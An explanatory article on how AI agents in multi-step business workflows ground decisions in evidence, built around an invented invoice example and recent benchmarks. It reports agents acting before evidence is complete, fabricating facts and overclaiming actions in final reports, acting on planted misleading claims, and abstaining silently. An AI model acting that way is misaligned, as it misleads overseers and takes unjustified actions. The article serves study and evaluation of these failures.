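# Grounding AI Agents' Decisions in Verified Evidence across Multi-Step Business Workflows

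## What it means for an agent's decision to rest on evidence

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions in outside software, reading the results and choosing again. Companies give agents office work that takes many steps, such as approving invoices, sorting security reports or changing travel bookings. At each step, the agent makes a small decision, such as which record to open, whether two figures match or whether to pay. Agents base some of these decisions on records they have read and others on things they merely asserted, and the finished work can look the same either way.

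### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic's *agent loop*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, describes the usual cycle. The model receives an instruction, descriptions of the tools it may use and the conversation so far. It answers with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request to outside software, such as a database query or a payment. The surrounding program runs the call and returns the result to the model, which chooses its next step. When the model replies without a tool call, the loop ends and that reply is the final report. In Anthropic's example, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that all of them pass. Larger tasks can chain dozens of calls.

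An observation is anything a tool call, document or message returns to the agent, and a trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, calls, observations and messages in one run. Most calls only read information. A write action, such as cancelling a booking or releasing money, changes something outside the agent. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) compare the two to moves on a Rubik's Cube. Rotating the whole cube reveals a hidden side without changing the puzzle, as when an agent looks up a purchase order, while turning one face changes the puzzle, as a write action does. They argue that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready for the decision before it takes a write action, because longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the agent has never observed.

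*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) joined a language model to a searchable store of documents. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) defined a test for whether a source supports a generated sentence. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) had a model alternate written reasoning with actions and observations, a pattern most agents still follow.

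### An invented invoice

In an invented example, a company's agent receives a supplier's invoice for 48,000 euros. It opens the purchase order, which lists a price of 46,000 euros, and the delivery record, which shows that the goods arrived in full. It then looks up the approval policy, under which it may approve invoices of up to 50,000 euros. It approves the payment and gives this reason in its final report: "the supplier confirmed the new price". The trace contains no email, contract amendment or call note in which the supplier did so.

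The goods arrived, the amount is within the limit and the payment went through without an error. But 2,000 euros depend on one claim that nothing the agent read supports.

Evidence here means an observation from an identified source that bears on whether a claim is true or an action is permitted. A decision is grounded when evidence the agent obtained beforehand supports every claim the decision requires. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that a program can check. Each action *a* has a set of required facts, *R(a)*, and counts as supported only if the agent has established every fact in *R(a)* before carrying out *a*. Each fact must also concern the right thing at the right time. An agent that reads an amount of $49.99 on one charge has not established the amount of another charge, even if the two amounts are equal.

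For the invoice, *R(a)* would contain at least four facts: the invoice belongs to this order, the goods arrived, the company agreed to pay 48,000 euros, and the agent has authority over that sum. The agent established three of them. Finding a price amendment the next day would show that the payment was right, but the agent would still have made the decision without establishing the fourth fact.

Current agents often act too early. Lin and colleagues ran five recent models, each inside two control programs, on simulated tasks in customer service, finance, healthcare and other fields. Among runs in which the agent tried to act on a task requiring a single write action, it acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the configuration. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten configurations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time, so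 the problem lay mostly in the investigation and rarely in the execution. The agents were not told which facts the graders required, so some of the early actions may reflect a different view of what the task demanded.

### Grounded and true

Whether a decision is grounded and whether it is correct are separate matters. Suppose that the agent either did or did not read a price amendment for this order before it approved the invoice:

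| | The company had agreed to 48,000 euros | The company had not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read an amendment | Grounded and correct | Grounded but wrong: the record is false |
| The agent read no amendment | Correct but ungrounded: a lucky guess | Neither grounded nor correct |

The false record might come from a clerk who entered another order's amendment under this order's number. A careful human would have approved the invoice too, and whoever keeps the records is responsible for correcting them. A grounded decision can therefore still be wrong if its sources are wrong. Rashkin and colleagues test only whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. They deliberately leave the truth of s and the quality of P to other measures.

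The lucky guess is harder to notice, since anyone who checks only the outcome finds a correct payment. It matters because an agent that guesses will pay the next invoice the same way, even though no amendment exists for it. In 2022, Yao and colleagues read samples of 50 correct answers and found invented reasoning or facts behind 6% of those from the model with tools and 14% of those from a model that reasoned without them.

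Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, looked for something similar in tasks where the visible page often suggests the wrong action and the decisive record lies deeper. On refund and fraud cases in a shop's back office, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.0% for its decisions and 28.6% for its reasoning. Decisions outscored reasoning in nearly all of the 24 pairings of model and task domain. The gap doesn't directly measure how often agents guessed correctly, because a model choosing from a short menu of verdicts earns some points by chance, near-equivalent verdicts earned partial credit, and a model judge (a language model that grades text against a stated criterion) marked the reasoning. Still, the results are clear enough to show that a score for decisions alone overstates how often these agents had good reasons.

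*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 100 replies from a small model into roughly these four categories. The model had to choose an option while misleading material sat among the authorised evidence. Of its replies, 70 were correct with grounded reasoning, 19 were wrong with grounded reasoning, 8 were correct with weak grounding, and 3 were wrong with weak grounding. The 19 are a different kind of failure from the clerk's misfiled amendment. In the published example, the quoted document was genuine, but it described how officials had reached a policy decision, and the model took it as proof of outside influence that the other evidence refuted. In the paper's words, the agent "treated relevance as sufficiency". The paper's grounding score checks each stated reason against its citation, but not whether the reasons together support the conclusion. By the stricter definition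 above, such a decision is ungrounded, since no evidence supported the claim it depended on.

### Support and influence

Evidence supports a claim when it gives good reason to accept the claim. An input influences an output when it helps to cause the output, whether or not it justifies it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, gives a test for each. To judge support, an outsider reads both and decides whether the evidence warrants the claim, regardless of what happened in the run. The test for influence is to remove the input, run the agent again and see whether the output changes.

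Suppose the example invoice carries a printed line, "price as agreed". The agent approves the invoice because of that line, and would otherwise have sent it back with a query. But the line is weak evidence for the price, because the supplier wrote it. The company's files also hold an amendment that does support the price, but nobody opened it, so it had no influence on the decision.

Before agents were common, *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguished sources that support a statement from sources that led the model to produce it. *ContextCite* (2024) shows why finding the second kind can be useful. If a model misreads a passage in its input and writes something false, a search for causes finds that passage, while a search for supporting sources may find nothing.

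An agent's stated probabilities and citations can both be unreliable guides to what influenced its decision. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) reports that when agents received relevant-looking context on unanswerable questions, their decisions moved by 48 points while their stated probabilities moved by 3. The study attributes this to the authoritative presentation of the material, which the agents treated as grounds for acting. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, removed documents one at a time from a small model's input and compared the new answers with the old. In their worked example, one cited source had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones shifted the output. Their cut-off marks about half of the documents as influential by design, so the mismatch between citation and influence is more informative than the exact count.

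Lin and colleagues do not require evidence to have caused a decision for the decision to count as grounded. They acknowledge that a trace shows what information an agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on internally. An agent could therefore read the amendment, ignore it, approve because of the printed line, and still pass. Checking whether the evidence caused a decision would mean re-running the decision with pieces of evidence removed. Asking the agent for its reasons is no substitute, since Wang and colleagues class a model's stated rationale as a self-report. Lin and colleagues ran this test on 43 cases with three configurations, making one decisive record unavailable. The agents acted less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, so the record had some influence, but they still acted in about half of the runs.

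### What the invoice requires

The example yields seven requirements for a decision that a business could defend.

1. The agent may rely on the source. The supplier gains from a higher price, so even a genuine email from the supplier would establish only what the supplier wants to charge. Whether the company agreed is a matter for the company's own purchasing records.

2. The source supports the claim. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) takes the statement that an account exceeded a limit. To support it, one needs the account's value, the limit that applies, and the units and timing of both. A document can contain the same account and the same numbers and still show a value below the limit.

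3. The evidence is sufficient. The order, the delivery record and the policy are all sound, and together they leave the price unexplained. While the missing record may still be within reach, the agent should keep looking. If it finds nothing, it should abstain, which means declining to conclude or act for want of evidence. Lin and colleagues also fail an agent that stops before investigating, because it has not established why it should refuse.

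4. The link between claim and source survives later steps. In a long run, Anthropic's software replaces older messages with a summary, and the documentation warns that early instructions may drop out. Liu and colleagues note the same danger when one agent hands work to another: a summary may omit provenance, the recorded history of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it on the way. "The supplier may have confirmed" can then reach the next agent as "the supplier confirmed". *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), on teams of research agents, asks each agent to stay faithful to its cited inputs, carry their citations forward and leave uncited inputs alone.

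5. The action is permitted. More evidence cannot buy more authority: as *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) points out, further observations can reduce an agent's uncertainty but cannot relax its permissions. With a flawless amendment in hand, the agent still could not approve 52,000 euros. Nor does the limit of 50,000 justify paying 48,000. A gate, a program outside the model that allows or refuses an action by a fixed rule, can enforce such limits; the one in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) can also send a call to a human for approval.

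6. The final account is true. A manager who reads that the supplier confirmed the price has no reason to open the file. Had the agent written that it telephoned the supplier, this would be an overclaim: a statement by an agent that it did something its own trace shows it did not do. Sakib and colleagues found fabricated facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs, by checking names, numbers and addresses in each agent's reasoning against the known facts of the case and the pages it had visited.

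7. An outsider can check all of this. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that store each decision with its goal, the constraints that applied and references to the evidence; others link the same items in a provenance graph. Order matters as much as content. In a worked example from *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026), the auditor asks whether the record of human approval dates from before the action. For the invoice, an auditor should be able to find the price amendment, or establish that the agent never had one, without taking the agent's word for it.

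## Deciding which sources an agent may rely on

In the invoice example, the agent paid 2,000 euros on a claim that no record supported. Suppose it had looked further before paying and found three documents about the price. An email, sent last week under the name of the supplier's account manager, gives 48,000 euros "as discussed". A two-year-old price list in a shared folder gives a total of 44,000 euros for the same goods. The signed contract sets the price at 46,000 euros, which matches the purchase order, and allows changes only through an amendment that both companies sign.

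### What makes a document fit to act on

Auditors have long had to rank documents like these. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its current standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, generally gives more weight to a knowledgeable source outside the company than to the company's internal sources alone. An earlier version, *Auditing Standard No. 15*, also gives more weight to original documents and to evidence the auditor obtains directly.

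An agent that pays invoices can't copy that ranking unchanged. Auditors prefer outside sources because a company may misstate its own accounts, but here the outside source is the supplier, who has an interest in being paid. A rule based only on independence from the company would rank the supplier's email above the contract.

Each document needs checking for origin (where it came from), authority (whether its source can settle the question at hand), currency (whether it applies at the relevant date), and integrity (whether anyone has altered it).

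| | Email | Price list | Signed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | A display name that anyone could type | No known author | Both companies, through the contract archive |
| Authority over the price | Shows only what the supplier wants | Shows general prices before negotiation | Settles it |
| Currency | Recent, but cannot amend the contract | Two years old | In force until both sides amend it |
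| Integrity | Anyone forwarding it could edit the text | Anyone with access to the folder could edit it | Signed copy in a locked archive |

Which source has the most authority depends on the question. If a manager asked what the supplier now wants to charge, the email would be the best evidence of the three. An agent can easily mistake the newest document for the one in force. Here, the contract is still in force even though it is older than the email.

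Integrity covers every step by which a document reached the agent. PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) describes a new duty for auditors who receive electronic information that a company obtained from outside sources. They must find out where the information came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, and they must test it. A scanned contract has also been processed before it reaches the agent. If the scanning software misread a digit, the agent could rely on a price that differs from the one in the signed contract.

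The company also needs a rule for conflicts between sources, written before any invoice arrives. It might rank a signed amendment first, then the contract, the purchase order and the price list. Letters and emails could prompt a query but never change a price. Under that rule the company owes 46,000 euros, and the agent should hold the invoice and look for an amendment.

### Recency, repetition and polish

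Many agents find documents through similarity search, which returns the passages closest in meaning to a question but cannot distinguish a current fact from the one it replaced. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a store with two notes, one listing a service's port as 8000 and a later one listing it as 8080. Both match a question about the port almost equally well. The paper proposes that when two entries give different values for the same subject and relation (here, the service and its port), the newer entry replaces the older, regardless of how they are worded.

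Used alone on the invoice, that rule would let a supplier change the price by sending an email, because the email and the contract both give a price for the same goods and the email is newer. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of several agents, adds a condition that would prevent this. If a new claim comes from a less authoritative source than the stored claim, the software keeps it as a candidate instead of merging the two automatically.

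*ConflictRAG* (2026) resolves conflicts between documents according to the type of conflict. It favours the latest document when they cover different periods, and presents every view with its source when opinions differ. When facts contradict each other, it scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. A language model assigns those scores, so this is a weaker safeguard than a ranking the company fixed in advance. The paper also warns that the consistency score may favour a mistaken majority.

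Without an explicit rule, the model's own preferences determine which sources an agent relies on. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting statements about fictional people, places and products, attributed to fictional sources. The models generally preferred government bodies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. An email thread repeats a claim in this way when every reply quotes a supplier's figure. Most models also chose an answer more often than they chose "Can't be answered", although nothing they had read could settle the conflict. These are older models, so the effects may differ in current ones.

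A professional appearance can have a similar influence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which one of four sources disagreed with the others. In some versions, that source described a sound method but reported impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too narrow for its 2,400 data points. The models nearly always caught the error when they reviewed the claim alone. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

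Telling the models exactly which checks to perform had mixed results. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible figures fell by 0.39, but its reliance on valid figures also fell by 0.18. Two other models relied slightly more on the impossible figures. Pradhan and Goley call the outcome blanket scepticism, which seems a little too strong for Opus because it discounted the impossible figures more than the valid ones.

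*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle conflicts in ordinary office files. It simulated 30 projects with 7,140 records, including chats, emails, reports and slides, and left superseded versions in place. The best model overall, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 36.3% of questions correctly when sources disagreed, and 32.5% when the answer depended on a record's history. In one case, a team had moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September. The model gave the current deadline correctly, but also answered 2 September when asked for the deadline before the change.

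In the runs that produced those scores, the search passed ten records to the model and found, on average, only 41.3% of the records needed. When it passed 50 records, it found 57.0%, and the two scores rose to 55.2% and 56.1%. So a good part of the failure came from the search rather than from how the model weighed the records. However, *StaleBench* (2026), which tests whether an agent's memory returns the current value when it holds both old and new ones, reports that a search improvement that looks strong when tested alone can make answers worse once a model reads the results.

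### When a plausible claim goes unchecked

An agent may also have access to the decisive record but act on something else. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) call this failure an evidence-grounding defect and introduce a benchmark, EnvTrustBench, to measure it. The defect occurs when an agent treats a claim it has observed as sufficient reason to act, without reconciling it with the current evidence available, and so acts wrongly given the true state of affairs. The definition excludes cases where the agent believes a false claim but still completes the task correctly. Every case in the benchmark gives the agent some way to discover the truth.

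To build a case, a person describes the job, where misleading information may enter, and how the agent could check it. A generating program turns this description into files, an outside environment, an instruction and a marking program. Together these fix the true state, the correct path, the false path and the verification route. The instruction describes an ordinary job and mentions neither the false path nor the need for a check. The marking program then examines what the agent produced or changed, and uses the trace to establish whether the misleading claim led to that result.

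In one of the 11 scenarios, which resembles the invoice example, the agent must choose the ledger for a billing reconciliation. The job request, a register of ledger sources and the policy all identify the current ledger. According to a guidance note, however, the work remains tied to an archived ledger for consistency with earlier reports. The agent fails if it selects the archived ledger. Other scenarios concern backups, expired credentials and database changes.

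Sheng and colleagues generated five cases per scenario, 55 in all, and ran each case five times on each of 14 combinations of model and agent software. Agents took the false path in 3,206 of the 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code had the lowest average failure rate, at 55.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw had the highest, at 96.4%.

The billing ledger was the hardest scenario, with an average failure rate of 93.4% and no combination below 80%. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code failed every billing run, yet it never took the false path when deciding whether a database change could proceed. Sheng and colleagues closely examined one database case, in which a downloaded helper program was presented as the latest handover and would have recorded an approval if run. The agent read the program without running it, recognised what it would do, and checked the approval records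 before deciding. It used the file as evidence about a possible action without accepting it as permission. This caution did not carry over to billing, which suggests that a good score in one kind of work is a poor guide to another.

The 83.3% figure shows that agents often did not use an available check under these test conditions, but it does not estimate how often they fail in everyday work. Every run contained a planted misleading claim, whereas many ordinary tasks would contain none. The framework also used a summary of the agents' behaviour in each round to shape the next case, so the cases are not a random sample of office work. Sheng and colleagues describe them as stress tests.

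Sheng and colleagues examined the source code of four agent programs and found enforceable controls over which commands an agent may run. But none of the four could force an agent to corroborate a claim before acting on it, and none kept general records of how fresh its information was.

### What the company's own words mean

A genuine, current document can still mislead an agent that misunderstands the company's terms. The example policy lets the agent approve invoices of up to 50,000 euros. An invoice for 48,000 euros plus 20% tax totals 57,600 euros, so it exceeds the limit only if the limit includes tax. The agent can't tell from general accounting knowledge whether the company meant to include it.

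A company can record such meanings in an ontology, a structured description of its terms, roles, measures and approval chains. *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan, 2026) tested the effect of supplying one to Claude Sonnet 4. The model answered 50 questions from five industries, three times under each of four conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.58 with no company material, 0.83 with plain paragraphs, 0.77 with a structured ontology, and 0.80 with the ontology and an added check of answer quality.

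The ontology helped most in the fields that training data probably covered least. Scores rose by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with an average of 0.12 in three English-language fields. Part of the difference arose because the Vietnamese scores started lower and had more room to rise. But the ontology also closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect score in the Vietnamese fields, at a little over half, compared with between about a quarter and just under half in the English-language fields.

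The extra material could lower scores on familiar subjects. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 on a question about payment-card security rules, and from 0.81 to 0.50 on one about a standard insurance ratio. Tuan suggests that the supplied text displaced knowledge the model already had, though problems with the grading may also have contributed.

The answer key came from the same source material as the ontology, so the test measures whether the model adopted the definitions it was given, not whether they were right. That is a fair test for a company's private vocabulary, but a weak one for questions about regulation. The same model also graded the answers, and Tuan is affiliated with the platform being tested. Plain paragraphs did no worse than the formal structure, so a company could reasonably start with a written glossary, as long as someone is responsible for it and dates its entries.

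### When the evidence is missing

An agent may apply the company's rule, find no amendment, and still have evidence that is not ready for a decision. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to improve such evidence. They use the term *epistemic action*, borrowed from cognitive science, for a step taken to improve the basis for a later choice.

Acquiring evidence means obtaining something the agent has not yet observed, for example by searching the contract archive or asking the purchasing department. More searching won't help if the agent already has the facts in an unhelpful form. For example, the contract might give a price per tonne without freight, while the invoice gives one total with freight included. The agent should then transform the evidence by converting both to the same basis and comparing them line by line, which might show that the 2,000 euros is a delivery charge.

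Probing means creating a situation in order to learn from its result. If the accounting software has a test mode, the agent could submit the invoice there and see which matching rule rejects it. Liu and colleagues warn that probing a person or another agent can change the behaviour being studied. The agent can avoid prompting a yes by asking a purchasing manager which document sets the price instead of asking, "You agreed to 48,000, didn't you?"

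A standard rule from decision theory determines when the agent should stop gathering evidence. Let *I* be the current evidence, *e* a possible step, *I(e)* the evidence after that step and *c(e)* the step's cost. *V(I)* is the expected value of the decision the agent would make with evidence *I*. The agent should choose the step with the highest expected *V(I(e))* minus *c(e)*. Deciding immediately counts as a step with zero cost that leaves the evidence unchanged.

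Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the company agreed to the higher price. Paying the invoice if it is wrong would lose 2,000 euros, and returning it if it is correct would cost 300 euros in late fees. The expected loss is then 1,400 euros for paying now and 90 euros for returning the invoice. If a 5-euro search of the archive would establish whether the company agreed, the agent should search. If only a lawyer charging 200 euros could establish this, the agent should return the invoice.

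In practice, the probabilities are hard to estimate. The rule also ranks only the steps that the software makes available. An agent without access to the contract archive can't choose to search it, however well it estimates the value of doing so. Liu and colleagues therefore place much of the responsibility on the designers of tools and interfaces. They add that an auditor can judge a step later only if the trace includes the pending decision, the evidence before and after the step, and the change the agent expected. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment.

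### Records the agent may not open

An agent may fail to find a record because it doesn't have permission to read it. If the company's lawyers keep amendments in a restricted folder, the agent may search every file it can open and report that there is no amendment, when it has only established that there is none in those files.

*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether systems recognise this limit. The benchmark has 72 tasks on company acquisitions, compliance audits and security incidents, each with six synthetic documents. In 58 tasks, the agent lacks permission to see a document that matters. In the other 14, it can see everything it needs, so a system that always refuses does badly. Only half of the tasks permit a partial answer that states what is missing.

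In one acquisition task, the documents the agent can read support a recommendation to proceed with caution. However, a restricted annex that it cannot read describes an uninsured liability, which makes blocking the deal the correct recommendation. The agent can see from a tracking document that restricted compartments are excluded, so it should withhold a recommendation and name the missing material.

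The main measure is the unsafe completeness rate, which is the share of tasks with material evidence missing where the system gives an answer that appears complete and does not correctly report the gap. Tallam first scored simple fixed programs. One that always answered from the visible files was unsafe in 100% of the incomplete tasks, and one that reported every gap was unsafe in none. Both results follow from how the programs were designed, so they confirm that the scoring works but don't show how language models behave.

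The models did much better than the silent program. On acquisitions, Claude Haiku failed on six of 21 incomplete tasks (28.6%) and GPT-4o failed on one. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and a small Llama model had no failures, and all five models had none on compliance audits. In the security tasks, Haiku made the opposite mistake, withholding answers in 21.4% of cases where a partial answer was allowed.

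Explaining the gap was harder. The benchmark scores each report on how well it identifies the missing material and the affected conclusions. Opus scored between 0.74 and 0.79 out of 1, and the Llama model scored at most 0.38. Tallam calls these results preliminary, partly because the models ran through different services. The worked example also includes an explicit notice of restricted files. An agent in a real company might see no sign that a folder exists, and the search tool would then have to report what it left out.

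For the invoice, the agent would do better to report that the purchasing files contain no amendment, that it cannot open the legal archive, and that the price is therefore unconfirmed. Reporting that no amendment exists would be unsafe, because the legal archive may contain one.

### Declining to act

When further steps are unavailable or cost too much, the agent should abstain and pass the matter to someone who can settle it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and abstain from the other, which is identical except for a single change that makes going ahead unjustified. A model earns credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

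Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, with an average success rate of 28%. In one such task, a file's own details listed its version as 2024 while the official register listed 2025, and the agent had to notice the conflict before preparing a briefing from the file. On these pairs, models completed the sound task far more often than they declined the unsound one.

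When the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures occurred after a tool had already returned the warning sign. More searching would not have helped those agents, since they had the evidence and carried on. The order of steps also matters. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, when it was too late for declining to be useful.

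A model that often declines questions may simply be reluctant to answer. In the office-file test by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 87.4% of unanswerable questions and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.5%, although Sol was more accurate overall. When the search returned 50 records instead of ten, Flash's rate fell to 74.7%. The extra loosely related documents may have made an answer look better supported than it was, but the evidence is weak because the test had only 87 unanswerable questions.

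An agent that abstains also has to tell a person. The agents that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested declined properly in 59.9% of the tasks that called for abstention. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never made clear that they were holding back. In a payments office, that could leave an invoice unpaid with nobody looking at it. The agent in the example should hold the payment, send the purchasing manager the contract and the email, and ask only whether both companies signed an amendment to this price.

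## Testing whether a source supports a claim

While the payment is on hold, the agent sends the purchasing manager a note explaining why. The note gives the contract price, delivery date, approval limit and several other facts, and cites a record for most of them. The manager probably won't open every record, so a program should first check that each one supports the statement it is cited for.

### Splitting an answer and finding its sources

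To check an answer, a program usually splits it into separate claims, finds the passage or record the agent cited for each, judges whether that source supports the claim, and keeps, corrects or removes the claim.

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because a source can support only part of it. For example, an agent might write "The contract sets the price at 46,000 euros and allows no changes" when the contract sets that price but allows signed amendments. The program must also keep the words that limit a claim. If it changes "the purchasing files contain no amendment" to "there is no amendment", it will test something the agent never wrote. Some claims need words added before they can be tested. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a citation attached to the single word "tallest", where the full claim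 is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) matches claims to sources in web reports with an ordinary parser and no language model. The parser applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This fits how models usually cite, but it can also attach a source to unrelated sentences.

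The program then has to open the source, which may not exist. In July 2025 an Australian government department published a 237-page report on automated penalties in the welfare system. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He found up to 20 errors. According to the Associated Press in October 2025, the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee. The corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. Looking up each reference before publication would have exposed the invented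 ones without requiring any judgement about what a source means.

Recent research agents, which search for sources and write cited reports, seem to invent references less often. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a literature search in which five of seven agents, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, invented none. But a real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 genuine citations that three open-weight models gave in answers to biomedical questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%, although a second model judge put that last share at 10.6%.

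A source on the right topic can still contradict the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted the claim that a Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum, and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

The checker should also read the whole source. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that reading only the opening of each passage makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher. A checker that reads only part of a long contract could easily miss the price clause.

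When a claim fails the check, Goo and colleagues' program looks for a better source among the passages the agent already has. In one case, an agent wrote that certain attacks can reveal leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage that said only that training data may be sensitive. Another passage described such an attack, so the program moved the citation without changing the sentence. In another case, no passage supported the claim, so the program marked it as unverified for a person to review. The program finds replacements by keyword search, which ranked the right passage first for 69% of 1,375 test questions. A contradicting passage often uses the same words as a supporting one, so the program checks each replacement before moving the citation. Goo and colleagues found that most claims the program rightly flagged in real agent answers had no supporting passage, so moving citations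 fixes only a minority of failures.

### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation. Suppose an agent's note makes 10 claims that need a source. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%.

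Published scores depend on how each study defines recall and precision. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a model judge first decides whether an uncited sentence needs a source. Introductory phrases and summaries of cited claims don't need one. An uncited factual claim does, and it scores zero for recall. The precision test is lenient, because a citation passes if the source supports some key points of the claim. A study that requires full support would give the same text a lower precision score.

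*DeepTRACE* (2025) counts every source that supports each statement, whether or not the writer cited it. In its example, four of the seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 4/7. The example contains ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the writer cited four of them, so what the paper calls citation thoroughness is 4/10. Unlike recall, thoroughness falls when a writer cites one good source and omits another that supports the statement equally well.

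An agent can also improve its scores by writing less. If it deletes the two uncited claims and the two with failed citations, precision and recall both rise to 100%. But one of the deleted claims might be that the agent could not open the legal archive, which the manager needs to know. A company should therefore also list the facts that every such note must contain.

### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker compares values exactly. If the note gives a price of 46,000 euros, a program can look up the order in the contract database and compare the amount and currency. This is the best choice when the claim corresponds to a database field, but it is less reliable when the program has to find the value in ordinary text. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) report in *Cited but Unused* that their software once matched "1982" inside "1982-83" and could read 4,000 as 000.

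Exact comparison also works for quotations. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) asked models to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Under its most generous rule for pairing quotes with claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied a matching quote for 100% of its claims and Claude Opus 5 for 98.3%, compared with 63.2% for the older GPT-4.1 mini. A match proves that the words are in the source, but not that they support the claim. For example, an exact quote of "prices may change by signed amendment" does not show that anyone signed an amendment.

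An entailment model is a language model trained on pairs of texts to judge whether one implies the other. It is usually small and cheap to run. A model judge is general-purpose and works from written instructions. Goo and colleagues compared both kinds on 208 scientific claims that people had already labelled:

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught |
|---|---|---|
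| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, used as a judge | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

These checkers differ mainly in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs so that each checker caught the same share of unsupported claims, the three performed about equally well. At the checkers' usual settings, though, the measured rate of unsupported citations in the same agent answers ranged from about 3% to about 18% across five of them. Of the citations one checker flagged, another accepted 60% to 80%.

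Newer model judges do better but still reject many good citations. Leung and colleagues tested eight of them on 624 pairs of claims and citations with human-reviewed labels. The judges rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims. They caught about 86% of the subtlest planted errors, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person, and nearly all claims that reversed the truth. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, yet no judge was clearly best at deciding factual support. All the pairs came from one report with many deliberate errors, so the rates may differ on ordinary business documents.

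### How many flags are right

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 lack support. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unsupported claims | 40 | 10 |
| 950 supported claims | 95 | 855 |

The checker raises 135 flags, but only 40, or about 30%, are correct. It also misses ten unsupported claims. The check is still useful because it reduces the share of unsupported claims from 5% before checking to about 1.2% among the claims that pass. But a reviewer who finds that seven flags in ten are false may start to dismiss them all.

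A checker's flags are more often right when unsupported claims are common. If 400 of the 1,000 claims lacked support, the same checker would raise 380 flags, of which 320 would be right, and miss the other 80 unsupported claims. A company therefore can't tell how useful a checker will be from its error rates alone.

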